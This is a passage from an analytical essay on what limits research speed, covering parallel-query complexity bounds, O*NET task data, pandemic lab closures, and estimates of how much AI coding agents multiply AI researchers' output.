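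Balkanski and Singer's proof uses a function whose earlier parts mask its later ones. They split the variables into r + 1 blocks, each with its own secret pattern of plus and minus signs. The function's value at any point is the largest of r + 1 terms, one for each block, and each term starts slightly lower than the one before. If the algorithm has no information about the patterns, the signs mostly cancel out at the points it queries, and every term stays near its starting level. The first block's term is then the largest, so every query returns information about the first block only. Once the algorithm finds the first pattern, it can lower that term enough to get information about the second block. It can find at most one pattern per round, so after r rounds it has almost no information about the last one.

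In the sitagliptin project, some experiments had to wait for the results of earlier ones. The team couldn't learn which mutations helped with the full ketone until it had enlarged the active site enough for the enzyme to act on it. It found out that the solvent was wrong only after the enzyme was good enough to try in a process.

The theorem doesn't prove that enzyme design needs many rounds. It assumes that the algorithm has no information about the function except the answers to its queries, while a protein engineer knows some chemistry and can look at structures. It also concerns the worst function for each algorithm, and real design problems aren't chosen to be hard for the method used on them. Finally, for eleven rounds, the bound rises above zero only when n, the number of variables, is more than about 1.2 million (taking the logarithm as natural), and an enzyme has only a few hundred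 positions. The theorem shows that some problems have rounds that can't be run in parallel, but finding out whether a particular project is one of them requires examining that project.

*Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) shows that, with n variables, parallel questions don't start to help until about √n rounds, up from the earlier limit of about n^(1/3). For a million variables, that is roughly 1,000 rounds instead of 100, ignoring logarithms. The paper also gives a faster method for problems that need more rounds than that. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) covers functions that may have some bumps. With one variable, as in the temperature search, the number of rounds falls in proportion to 1/log(P + 1) when the algorithm can ask P questions at once. With enough variables, extra questions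 don't change how the number of rounds grows.

The number of rounds of experiments a problem needs also depends on whether an approximate answer will do. Suppose a laboratory can run k of n possible experiments, and each experiment adds less information the more the laboratory has already chosen. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. The standard method adds the best remaining experiment one at a time, which takes k rounds and guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible total. Balkanski and Singer, in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (2018), found a method that takes only about log n rounds but guarantees just under a third, which a laboratory short of time might well accept.

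Finding the exact minimum of a submodular function is much harder to speed up with parallel queries. *Improved Lower Bounds for Submodular Function Minimization* (2022) proves that an algorithm making up to n^C queries per round can need n / (2C log₂ n) rounds, where n is the number of items. With 1,000 items and a million queries per round, that is still about 25 rounds.

### Trading tests and guesses against rounds

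Parallel tests and better guesses both reduce the number of rounds. We can compare them using the ordered search among a million options, where each round includes 9 tests and takes 2 days of thinking and 13 days of making and testing.

| Change | Rounds | Days per round | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 15 | 90 |
| Thinking ten times faster | 6 | 13.2 | 79 |
| 99 tests per round | 3 | 15 | 45 |
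| Reasoning first narrows a million options to a thousand | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| Both of the last two | 2 | 15 | 30 |

Here, extra tests and a better starting guess each save 45 days, about four times as much as thinking ten times faster would. The extra tests raise the total from 54 to 297, and whether that is affordable depends on the price of a test. The better guess needs no extra tests, but if the answer lies outside the thousand options, the search will fail and the team will have to start again with the rest.

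The savings from narrowing the options and from running tests in parallel overlap. With p tests in each round, narrowing the options by a factor of k saves about log k / log(p + 1) rounds. Narrowing them by a factor of 1,000 therefore saves about ten rounds with one test at a time, three with nine, and only one or two with 99. A well-equipped laboratory saves less calendar time through good judgement on a problem like this, because it can learn most of what it doesn't know by testing.

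Parallel tests make it safer to act on uncertain guesses. Yang and colleagues used networks to pick 90 enzymes for the second round, and about two thirds of them were no better than the best one the team already had. If the team could have tested only one enzyme per round, it would probably have needed about three rounds to find an improvement. By testing 90 at once, it found about 30 improvements in a single round.

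When each question emerges only after the previous one is answered, going from 9 tests per round to 99 would save almost nothing. The only way to skip a round would be to work out its result beforehand. The Merck chemists might have predicted from the ketone's poor solubility that they would need a different solvent, and Codexis could then have selected for tolerance to it from the start. Predicting all 25 or so mutations would have taken a much better understanding of proteins than anyone had in 2010.

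## Job task lists and the 2020 laboratory closures: how much research needs a physical place

Merck and Codexis needed a laboratory for all eleven rounds of their enzyme project because somebody had to run the reactions, whereas a mathematician may need only a desk. For most fields, nobody has counted the rounds of experiments or mapped which tasks depend on which. Lists of the tasks that make up each job give rougher evidence of how much research requires physical work and equipment. So does the spring of 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic shut laboratories and left many scientists with only the work they could do at home.

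The amount of physical work puts a rough upper limit on the labour-time share. A scientist who spends 40 per cent of working hours handling samples and instruments can spend at most about 60 per cent on thought-bound tasks. The actual share will usually be lower, because some of the remaining time goes to work that depends on other people, such as meetings.

### What O*NET records

The Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. An entry lists the tasks people do in the job, along with their skills, tools and working conditions. Much of this comes from surveys of people who do the job and of experts on it. O*NET's *What's New?* reports such data for 912 occupations as of August 2026.

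O*NET's *Task Ratings* uses a survey of workers to rate each task's relevance (the percentage of respondents who do it at all), importance and frequency. The survey has no question about how long a task takes, so the ratings don't measure each task's share of labour time. O*NET's *Task Statements* divides the tasks into core and supplemental. A core task has a relevance of at least 67 per cent and an average importance of at least 3 out of 5.

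O*NET's entry for *Medical Scientists, Except Epidemiologists* lists 14 tasks, from preparing tissue samples to writing grant applications. In the survey, 64 per cent of the scientists said they wore protective equipment every day, and 43 per cent said they handled objects or tools continually or almost continually. But 94 per cent used email every day, and 66 per cent spent about half their time sitting. These answers indicate that the job is split between bench and desk, but they don't show how many hours go to each.

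### Jobs that people could do at home

Early in the pandemic, economists used O*NET to estimate how much work could continue under lockdown. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) picked 15 survey answers that would rule out working from home. These included wearing protective equipment for most of the day, weekly exposure to disease, and rating handling objects, controlling machines or inspecting equipment as highly important. If an occupation met any of these conditions, they counted all its jobs as impossible to do at home. Otherwise, they counted them all as possible.

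By this rule, Americans could do 37 per cent of jobs at home, and those jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages. As a check, Dingel and Neiman each scored the occupations 0, 0.5 or 1 by their own judgement and averaged the two scores.

| Occupation group | Doable at home, from O*NET answers | Doable at home, by judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 100% | 100% |
| Education, training and library | 98% | 85% |
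| Architecture and engineering | 61% | 88% |
| Life, physical and social science | 54% | 36% |
| All US jobs | 37% | 32% |

Computing and mathematics jobs can be done at home according to both methods, but the two methods give very different figures for engineering, partly because of technicians. Based on the O*NET answers, 17 per cent of engineering technicians' jobs can be done at home, while Dingel and Neiman judged that all of them can. For science, their judgement gave a lower figure than the O*NET answers did.

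The 54 per cent for science is a share of jobs, not of working time. A biologist who wears gloves and goggles for most of the day meets one of the conditions, so the whole job counts as impossible at home, including the hours spent writing papers. An economist's job counts as wholly possible at home if it meets none of them. Dingel and Neiman call their estimate an upper bound on the share of jobs that can be done at home, because they looked only for features that clearly rule out home working and ignored many that would make it difficult.

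Some of the 15 conditions have nothing to do with equipment either. One is that working directly with the public is very important, and fundraisers fail the test even though most of them could presumably work by telephone. Conversely, a fully portable job can still include world-bound waiting, as when a programmer waits at home for a long computation.

### Fourteen tasks of a medical scientist

Task lists allow a finer division than whole jobs do. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), the research group Epoch AI labelled each of the medical scientists' 14 tasks by whether a person could do it with abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities. Writing reports, coding and proving theorems all counted as abstract reasoning.

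The table below lists these labels with O*NET's importance scores, which run up to 100. The division into core and supplemental tasks comes from VCCS's *Career Details*, a careers page for Virginia's community colleges that reproduces O*NET data.

| Task, shortened | Importance | Type | Reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow safety procedures with toxic materials | 92 | Core | No |
| Evaluate effects of drugs, gases and microorganisms | 91 | Core | No |
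| Plan and direct studies | 87 | Core | No |
| Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples | 87 | Core | No |
| Standardise drug dosages and procedures | 82 | Supplemental | Yes |
| Develop methods and instruments, analyse data | 78 | Core | No |
| Teach medical and laboratory procedures | 78 | Core | Yes |
| Study health and physiological processes | 77 | Supplemental | No |
| Write journal articles | 75 | Core | Yes |
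| Write grant applications | 75 | Core | Yes |
| Investigate the causes and spread of diseases | 73 | Supplemental | No |
| Use equipment such as electron microscopes | 70 | Supplemental | No |
| Confer with health departments and industry | 67 | Supplemental | Yes |
| Advise physicians and researchers | 60 | Supplemental | Yes |

Six of the 14 tasks (43 per cent) got a "yes". Weighting the tasks by importance lowers the share slightly, to 40 per cent (437 of 1,092 points). Epoch AI itself emphasised the five most important tasks, of which only one (20 per cent) got a "yes".

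That one task is standardising drug dosages, which O*NET classes as supplemental. Its importance score is high, so it must have missed the relevance threshold, meaning fewer than 67 per cent of the medical scientists surveyed did it at all. Three of the eight core tasks, or 38 per cent, got a "yes".

The labels support one step of Epoch AI's argument that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can take over research. Epoch AI acknowledges that they are guesses. The bigger problem here is that they don't directly measure how much of research is limited by thinking.

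### Planning a study does not count as reasoning

Epoch AI marked "plan and direct studies" as something that reasoning alone cannot do. Yet deciding what to study and how is one of the clearest examples of research work limited by thinking, and a scientist could do most of it without a laboratory. The "no" makes sense only as a judgement about AI. Epoch AI says research requires more than abstract reasoning, including long-context ability (keeping track of a lot of material at once) and coordination with other people. Directing a study takes both, and AI models in early 2025 were weak at long projects. If a later model could run a study from start to finish, the label would change to "yes" even though medical scientists' work involved no more thinking than before.

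Some of the "yes" labels are wrong for this purpose too. Teaching needs only language and logic by Epoch AI's definition, but a lecture takes about the same time however fast the lecturer thinks, because the students have to keep up. The time it takes to confer with a health department also depends on how fast the officials respond.

Relabelling the tasks shows how much the results depend on these choices. The middle column below changes only planning studies to "yes". The last column also changes the four tasks that combine thought with laboratory work: evaluating the effects of drugs, developing methods, studying physiology and investigating diseases. The three tasks still labelled as physical are following safety procedures, preparing samples and using equipment.

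| Way of counting | Epoch AI's labels | Planning counted as thinking | All mixed tasks counted as thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 tasks, counted equally | 43% | 50% | 79% |
| Weighted by importance | 40% | 48% | 77% |
| The five most important | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| The eight core tasks | 38% | 50% | 75% |

If these figures were shares of labour time, Amdahl's formula would cap a medical scientist's output at 1.25 times its current level for the lowest figure and 4.7 times for the highest. The range is that wide because a single task such as "study animal and human health" covers months of work, some at a bench and some at a desk, and the labeller has to choose one answer for all of it.

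Epoch AI then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three classes: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use but can be done from anywhere, and those that need a person physically present. Epoch AI concluded that the pattern for medical scientists held across the other occupations, with much of the work needing physical manipulation or advanced agency, which includes carrying out a complex project over a long period.

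These three classes suit the question of physical place better than a yes or no. For example, planning a study might fail the reasoning test even though nobody needs to be in a laboratory to do it. But one model assigned the labels from one-line descriptions, and mixed tasks were as hard for it to classify as they would be for a person.

### From how often to how long

Counting tasks equally and weighting them by importance are both poor substitutes for measuring hours. Following safety procedures has the highest importance score of the 14 tasks because carelessness with toxic materials could be disastrous, but medical scientists don't necessarily spend more time on it than on any other task.

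Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, use the frequency answers instead. They convert each answer into a number of occurrences per year. "Daily" becomes 260, for example, and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080, the number of hours in a full working year. The rarest category above "never" counts as 1. If a fraction p_r of an occupation's workers give the answer r, and that answer stands for w_r occurrences a year, the expected number of occurrences of a task is

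μ = Σ w_r p_r

and the task's share of the job is its μ divided by the sum of μ over all the tasks in that job. Bouquet and Sheffi calculated these shares for 11,775 tasks in 661 occupations. In the average occupation, the top three tasks took up 31 per cent of the work.

The shares measure time only if all the tasks in a job take equally long each time they are done. Bouquet and Sheffi assume this because O*NET has no data on durations, and they warn that it may give too little weight to "deep work" that people do rarely but for long stretches. A good deal of research is work of this kind. For example, a medical scientist might use a cell-counting machine for an hour every working day but plan a new study only four times a year, spending 40 hours on it each time.

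| Task | Times a year | Hours each time | Hours a year | Share by frequency | Share by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the machine | 260 | 1 | 260 | 98.5% | 62% |
| Plan a study | 4 | 40 | 160 | 1.5% | 38% |

Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by recalculating the shares with all non-routine tasks taking longer than routine ones. When non-routine tasks took twice as long, the original shares still explained 86 per cent of the variation in the recalculated ones. At five times as long, they explained 56 per cent. Bouquet and Sheffi think task durations within a job are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten, while their frequency weights differ by a factor of up to 2,080, so they argue that frequency matters most.

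This is reassuring for most jobs but less so for science. With a ten-to-one limit, planning would still get only 13 per cent of the time in the example, and a scientist can easily spend minutes on one task and weeks on another. The test also lengthens all non-routine tasks by the same amount, so it can't detect errors in how time is divided between two non-routine tasks, such as planning an experiment and doing a delicate dissection.

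Still, Bouquet and Sheffi found that O*NET's importance ratings were only moderately correlated with their task shares, which is a reason to distrust the 40 per cent figure based on importance weights. Applying their shares to Epoch AI's labels would improve the estimate, though it would keep the bias against rare, long tasks.

They also show how much the definition of thinking matters. They used Google's Gemini model to sort tasks into cognitive and manual, and cognitive tasks made up about 72 per cent of all work in the occupations they could match. Epoch AI's labels give only about 40 per cent for medical scientists, who surely think at least as much at work as the average American. "Cognitive" here includes data entry and basic bookkeeping, while Epoch AI's "abstract reasoning" excludes planning a study.

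### What happened when the laboratories closed

*Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of researchers in the United States and Europe during lockdown. The survey went out on 13 April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and within a week 4,535 principal investigators and other faculty had completed it. They reported their working hours before the pandemic and at the time of the survey, and how they divided those hours between research, fundraising, teaching and other duties.

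Average working time fell from 61 hours a week to 54. Research time fell by 24 per cent, more than any other kind of work, although 21 per cent of the scientists said they were spending more time on research than before. The fields differed by as much as a factor of four:

| Fields | Fall in research time |
|---|---|
| Biochemistry, biology, chemistry and chemical engineering | 30–40% |
| All fields, average | 24% |
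| Mathematics, statistics, computer science and economics | Smallest falls, perhaps about 10% |

A chemist who can't enter the laboratory can't run a reaction, and a biologist may lose cell cultures or animals that took months to prepare. A mathematician or economist can do nearly the same work at home if the data are online. Myers and colleagues likewise explain that the hardest-hit fields rely on physical laboratories and time-sensitive experiments.

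The gap between fields gives a rough estimate of how much research time depends on a laboratory. If working from home in a pandemic had reduced research time by 10 per cent in every field, bench scientists would have had 90 per cent of theirs left. They reported 60 to 70 per cent, so the closures would account for a loss of 22 to 33 per cent of the research time they would otherwise have had.

That is a little below the figure for the industrial chemists of 1957, who spent 39 per cent of their research time using or setting up equipment. But the newer figure comes from principal investigators, who run laboratories where students and technicians do much of the bench work. A survey of doctoral students might well have found a larger fall.

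### Why the closures are only a rough test

The survey's main weakness is its sample. Only 1.6 per cent of the scientists Myers and colleagues contacted responded, and those with strong feelings about their situation were probably the most likely to respond. The sample also overrepresented women and parents compared with a national survey of American PhD holders.

Having a young child affected scientists' research time about as much as needing a laboratory did. Scientists with a child aged five or under reported a 17 per cent larger fall in research time than otherwise similar colleagues, and women reported a 5 per cent larger fall than men. Parents lost this time to childcare, whether or not their research was physical. After Myers and colleagues adjusted for this, scientists in bench fields still reported unusually large falls.

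Their analysis also found that, with everything else held constant, the closure of a scientist's own facility made virtually no difference. This seems to contradict the explanation for the gap between fields, but it may be a result of averaging. Closing a building disrupts chemists' work a lot and mathematicians' work very little, so a single estimate of the effect of closure would average the two, and most of the difference would show up as an effect of field.

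The survey's definition of research is another problem because it included writing as well as planning experiments and collecting and analysing data. A biologist who stopped running experiments and spent the same hours on an overdue paper would have reported no loss of research time. Anyone who did this made the laboratory look less necessary than it was. Researchers could switch to writing only while they had data to write up. A laboratory that had just finished a long series of experiments could keep its members busy for months, but most laboratories would have run out of data after a year or two of closure.

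Lost working hours are also a poor measure of project delays. In the invented project with 14-day incubations, set-up is 29 per cent of the scientist's labour, so closing the laboratory would cut working hours by at most that share if the scientist could fill the rest with design and analysis. But no new round could begin, so once the scientist had analysed the last results and designed the next experiment, every further day of closure would delay the project by a day.

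### The losses that showed up later

Most of the lost working hours had returned by January 2021. Gao, Yin and colleagues repeated the survey that month for *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (2021), with 6,982 respondents across the two rounds. Total working time was 2.2 hours a week below its pre-pandemic level, compared with 7.1 hours below in April 2020.

Other measures had not recovered. About a third of the scientists had worked on COVID-19 during 2020, and they reported almost no change in output. The rest reported these changes from 2019:

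| Measure | Change, 2019 to 2020 |
|---|---|
| Total working time | −5% |
| New publications | −9% |
| New submissions | −15% |
| New projects started | −36% |

The losses were larger at earlier stages of research. New projects fell by about one per scientist, from roughly three in a normal year. Publication counts would have missed most of the loss, because a paper that came out in 2020 usually reported work from earlier years. Gao and colleagues suggest that scientists kept publishing by writing up existing research, submitting drafts earlier, and going back to old data.

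The fall in new projects was similar across fields, and only biochemists differed significantly from the average. If closed laboratories had caused the fall, bench fields should have suffered most again. Scientists who could do all their work at home also started far fewer projects, which Gao and colleagues call unexpected. They think the main causes were common to all of science. One may be the loss of face-to-face contact, since the proportion of new co-author pairs on papers unrelated to COVID-19 fell by about 5 per cent. They also mention extra teaching, stress and uncertainty about the future, but their data can't separate these possible causes.

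Access to equipment therefore explains only part of what scientists lost in 2020. Mathematicians' work is probably limited by thinking as much as any in science, yet they apparently started fewer new projects than usual even though they still had desks and computers.

### How well the two methods agree

The fields at the two extremes rank in the same order whether measured by job task lists or by research time lost in the 2020 closures. Dingel and Neiman found that everyone in computing and mathematics could work from home, and scientists in those fields lost the least research time. By their test, many life and physical scientists could not work from home, and bench scientists lost the most time.

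The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the task-based groups are broad. "Life, physical and social science" includes both chemists and economists, who were near opposite ends of the survey. Chemical engineers belong to the engineering group, where 61 or 88 per cent of jobs counted as doable from home, depending on the method, yet their field was among the hardest hit. US job statistics also class most professors as teachers, and Dingel and Neiman count 98 per cent of teachers as able to work from home. A chemistry professor who ran a laboratory would probably count as able to work from home in their figures and still have lost a third of their research time in April 2020.

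The two methods are less useful for judging how much research needs a physical place. By the O*NET answers, 46 per cent of jobs in the science group cannot be done from home, while bench scientists lost 30 to 40 per cent of their research time in the 2020 closures. The first figure counts people whose job has at least one feature that rules out working from home, and the second counts hours, so their similarity doesn't confirm either.

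By both measures, computer science is the field that least needs a physical place. That doesn't mean its thought-bound share is high, because its experiments run on machines that people can use from anywhere. A researcher at home in April 2020 could start a three-day computation as easily as one in the office, but still had to wait three days for the result.

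## AI researchers' hours and the share spent on code

While a long computation runs, an AI researcher can write the code for the next one. Coding has become much faster since 2025 because AI systems now do most of it. How much extra research this produces depends partly on the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Estimates of that share come from interviews, task lists and guesses.

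### What researchers told interviewers in 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI asked AI researchers about their work for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a study that the UK's AI Security Institute funded. The researchers spent little of their time forming hypotheses and planning, and more of it coding and debugging.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They said the time needed to write code usually limits small experiments, while large ones depend more on computing power. Faster coding would therefore let a company test many more ideas at small scale, although some techniques only work at large scale.

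The interviewers also asked the researchers to imagine that their company replaced each employee with 30 equally able digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. How much sooner would a real project of theirs have finished? Amdahl's formula can turn the answers into shares of project time. If thinking became 30 times faster and nothing else changed, an overall speed-up of S would imply a thought-bound share of

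p = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/30)

| Researcher | Speed-up of own project | Implied share | Wider AI progress in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 34% | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 52–93% | 5 years' worth in 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps much more | 91–94% | 60 years' worth in 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 93% | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | No estimate | | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 |

These shares are probably too high, because the copies could also divide up the work and choose better experiments. Researcher 3 thought that just using smaller experiments wherever possible could make the experimental part of a project ten times faster. The range, from 34 to 94 per cent, is also very wide for people in the same line of work. Forethought found the five researchers through its interviewers' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

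### Sixty tasks in six groups

O*NET's closest match to an AI researcher is "computer and information research scientist", a job with 15 listed tasks. One is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly everything the person does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published in June, offers a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six groups:

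| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, other people's work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Epoch AI tried to split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Epoch AI's tasks should therefore be easier to classify than the medical scientists' mixed tasks, such as "study health and physiological processes". Most of the deciding, designing, building and analysing is thought-bound, while much of the running is world-bound.

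But like O*NET, the list doesn't include hours. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective.

Anthropic has used the same scale for an index that does weight tasks by working time. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI itself performs. To calculate its own share, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's AI system, Claude, then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

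By this measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. The 26 per cent doesn't measure how many hours people saved. If supervising a task takes half as long as doing it, handing it over only doubles the researcher's speed on that task.

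### What OpenAI's agents do all day

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI applied Epoch AI's list to the logs of its coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code by themselves. It measured each category of the agents' output in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the tokens.

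Planning may still have been more than a minimal share of the research. A decision to abandon a project may take a week of thought and one line of text, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so most of the planning wouldn't appear in the agents' logs. The logs also can't be used to measure the share of researchers' hours spent on code, because as agents take over more of the coding, they produce more code tokens while people spend less time writing code.

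The agents' total activity has grown sharply. In mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays a day per researcher, according to The Rundown AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. This increase does not mean that researchers made discoveries 50 times as fast.

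Success rates are a better guide to how much time the agents save. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finished a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Task | Finished without help | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs (August to October) | 79% | |
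| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours (October) | 46% | 23% in March |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours (October) | 35% | 13% in March |
| Writing code to run and serve models (August to October) | 25% | |

If checking an agent's work takes a tenth as long as doing the task, and the researcher has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails, then a success rate of q reduces the researcher's average time to 0.1 + (1 − q) of what it was. Monitoring would go 3.2 times as fast, the two-to-four-hour tasks 1.6 times as fast, and serving code only 1.2 times as fast.

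This calculation is too pessimistic about failures, because a researcher can often rescue a task by correcting the agent partway through. In OpenAI's September data, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But the calculation may be too optimistic in another way, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep many of the harder ones. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate could explain part of the rise since March.

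### From eight times the code to 2.83 times the output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate researcher uplift from lines of code. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective output, before allowing for limits on computing power. An uplift of 2 means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

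Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day to its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so choosing a different baseline year from that period makes little difference. Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa began with the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

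Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else a researcher does, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. This share can serve as the exponent because a researcher maximizing Y would spend a fraction β of the day on code.

Kwa then assumed that AI speeds up only the coding. In this model, researchers go on dividing their time as before, so N stays the same while C becomes 8 times as large. Dividing the new output by the old one gives the uplift:

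U = 8^β

With half of the time spent on coding, the productivity uplift U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The half is a guess, roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable. Kwa is very uncertain about it and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The uplift would be 1.87 if coding took 30 per cent of the time and 4.29 if it took 70 per cent.

Amdahl's formula gives a lower answer: making half of the work eight times faster speeds up the whole by 1.78 times. But the formula assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, so code output would also rise only 1.78 times, and could never more than double however fast coding became. Anthropic's engineers produced 8 times as much code, so either extra code can make up for some of the other work, or much of the extra code isn't contributing to research.

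### Why the elasticity of substitution hardly matters

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, more code can't make up for less of the other research work, or vice versa, and Amdahl's formula applies. At 1, Cobb–Douglas applies. At higher values, the two substitute for each other more easily. A researcher might, for example, write code to test a hundred settings instead of thinking about which three to test.

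Nobody knows σ for AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula:

U = [β g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here g is how many times faster an hour of coding has become. It can differ from 8, because researchers may now spend more or less of their time on code. The rise in code output, M, is linked to the other quantities by

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Setting M to 8 and β to a half gives:

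| σ | Speed of coding per hour, g | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects cancel out. If σ is 0.5, researchers soon have more code than they can use and move most of their time to other work. To produce 8 times the code in a third of the old coding time, they must code very fast, and they gain many hours for everything else. If σ is 2, extra code is more useful, so they spend most of the day on it, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code.

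Kwa also uses the table to rule out very low values of σ. If σ were 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times faster and take up only 3.5 per cent of researchers' time, which seems implausible.

The near-perfect cancellation is a coincidence. For σ near 1, the effect on the logarithm of U is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is 8. If code output had risen 30-fold instead, varying σ from 0.5 to 2 would move the uplift from 3.5 to 8.5. The method will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps growing.

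β doesn't affect where the cancellation happens, so the same approach works for other coding shares:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.78 | 1.87 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 70% | 4.31 | 4.29 | 4.50 |

The uplift changes by a few per cent across a row of the table but more than doubles down a column. A week of work sampling at an AI company in 2024 would have narrowed the estimate more than any amount of research on the elasticity.

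### Wordy code, useless code and misallocated time

The 8-fold rise may overstate the increase in useful code researchers produce, because AI systems could be writing more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95 per cent interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise.

Kwa doubts that the wordiness of AI-written code explains much more than a factor of 2 in the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was probably writing most of it. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters, and Kwa doesn't think the newer models are much wordier than the older ones.

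People also write code they would not have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites estimates by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI use increases lines of code more than tenfold but has a far smaller effect on software releases. If a similar gap exists inside AI companies, much of the extra code never ends up in finished work.

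The models also assume that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Researchers may instead write more code because it has become fun or because their employer encourages it. Suppose the best split is still half and half, but researchers now spend three quarters of their time on code. The other work then falls by half, and the Cobb–Douglas formula gives an uplift of √(8 × 0.5), or 2.

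| Change to the basic estimate (half of time spent coding) | Uplift | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | Kwa |
| AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than low-stakes code | 2.33 to 2.66 | Kwa |
| The same, and code is 1.83 times as wordy | 1.84 to 2.08 | Kwa |
| Code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of the rest is worthless | 1.63 | Invented example |
| Researchers spend 75% of their time coding when 50% would be best | 2.00 | Invented example |
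| AI also makes the other work 1.3 times faster | 3.22 | Kwa |

Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and Kwa thinks a value below 2 is unlikely. These are personal views, and others at METR disagree. In the invented example in the fourth row, two fairly modest corrections bring the uplift well below 2, which suggests why they disagree. The corrections would matter more if coding had taken less than half of researchers' time to begin with.

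In a separate July analysis, METR (2026) says code production is difficult to map to research productivity. Epoch AI has tried to avoid the problem of wordy code by measuring engineers' work in hours instead of lines. Three language models each estimate how long a code change would have taken a person, and the median estimate becomes the change's score. Epoch AI gave the models the title, the description and a sample of the code for each of more than 7,500 changes. This method should stop padding from counting as output, but it still gives a useless tool credit for the time a person would have needed to build it.

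Even if the uplift of 2.5 is correct, AI progress wouldn't be 2.5 times as fast, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa thinks this is probably why AI was still well short of doubling Anthropic's overall pace of progress, as the company reported in April 2026.

### How far to trust people's own estimates

Researchers can also estimate how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

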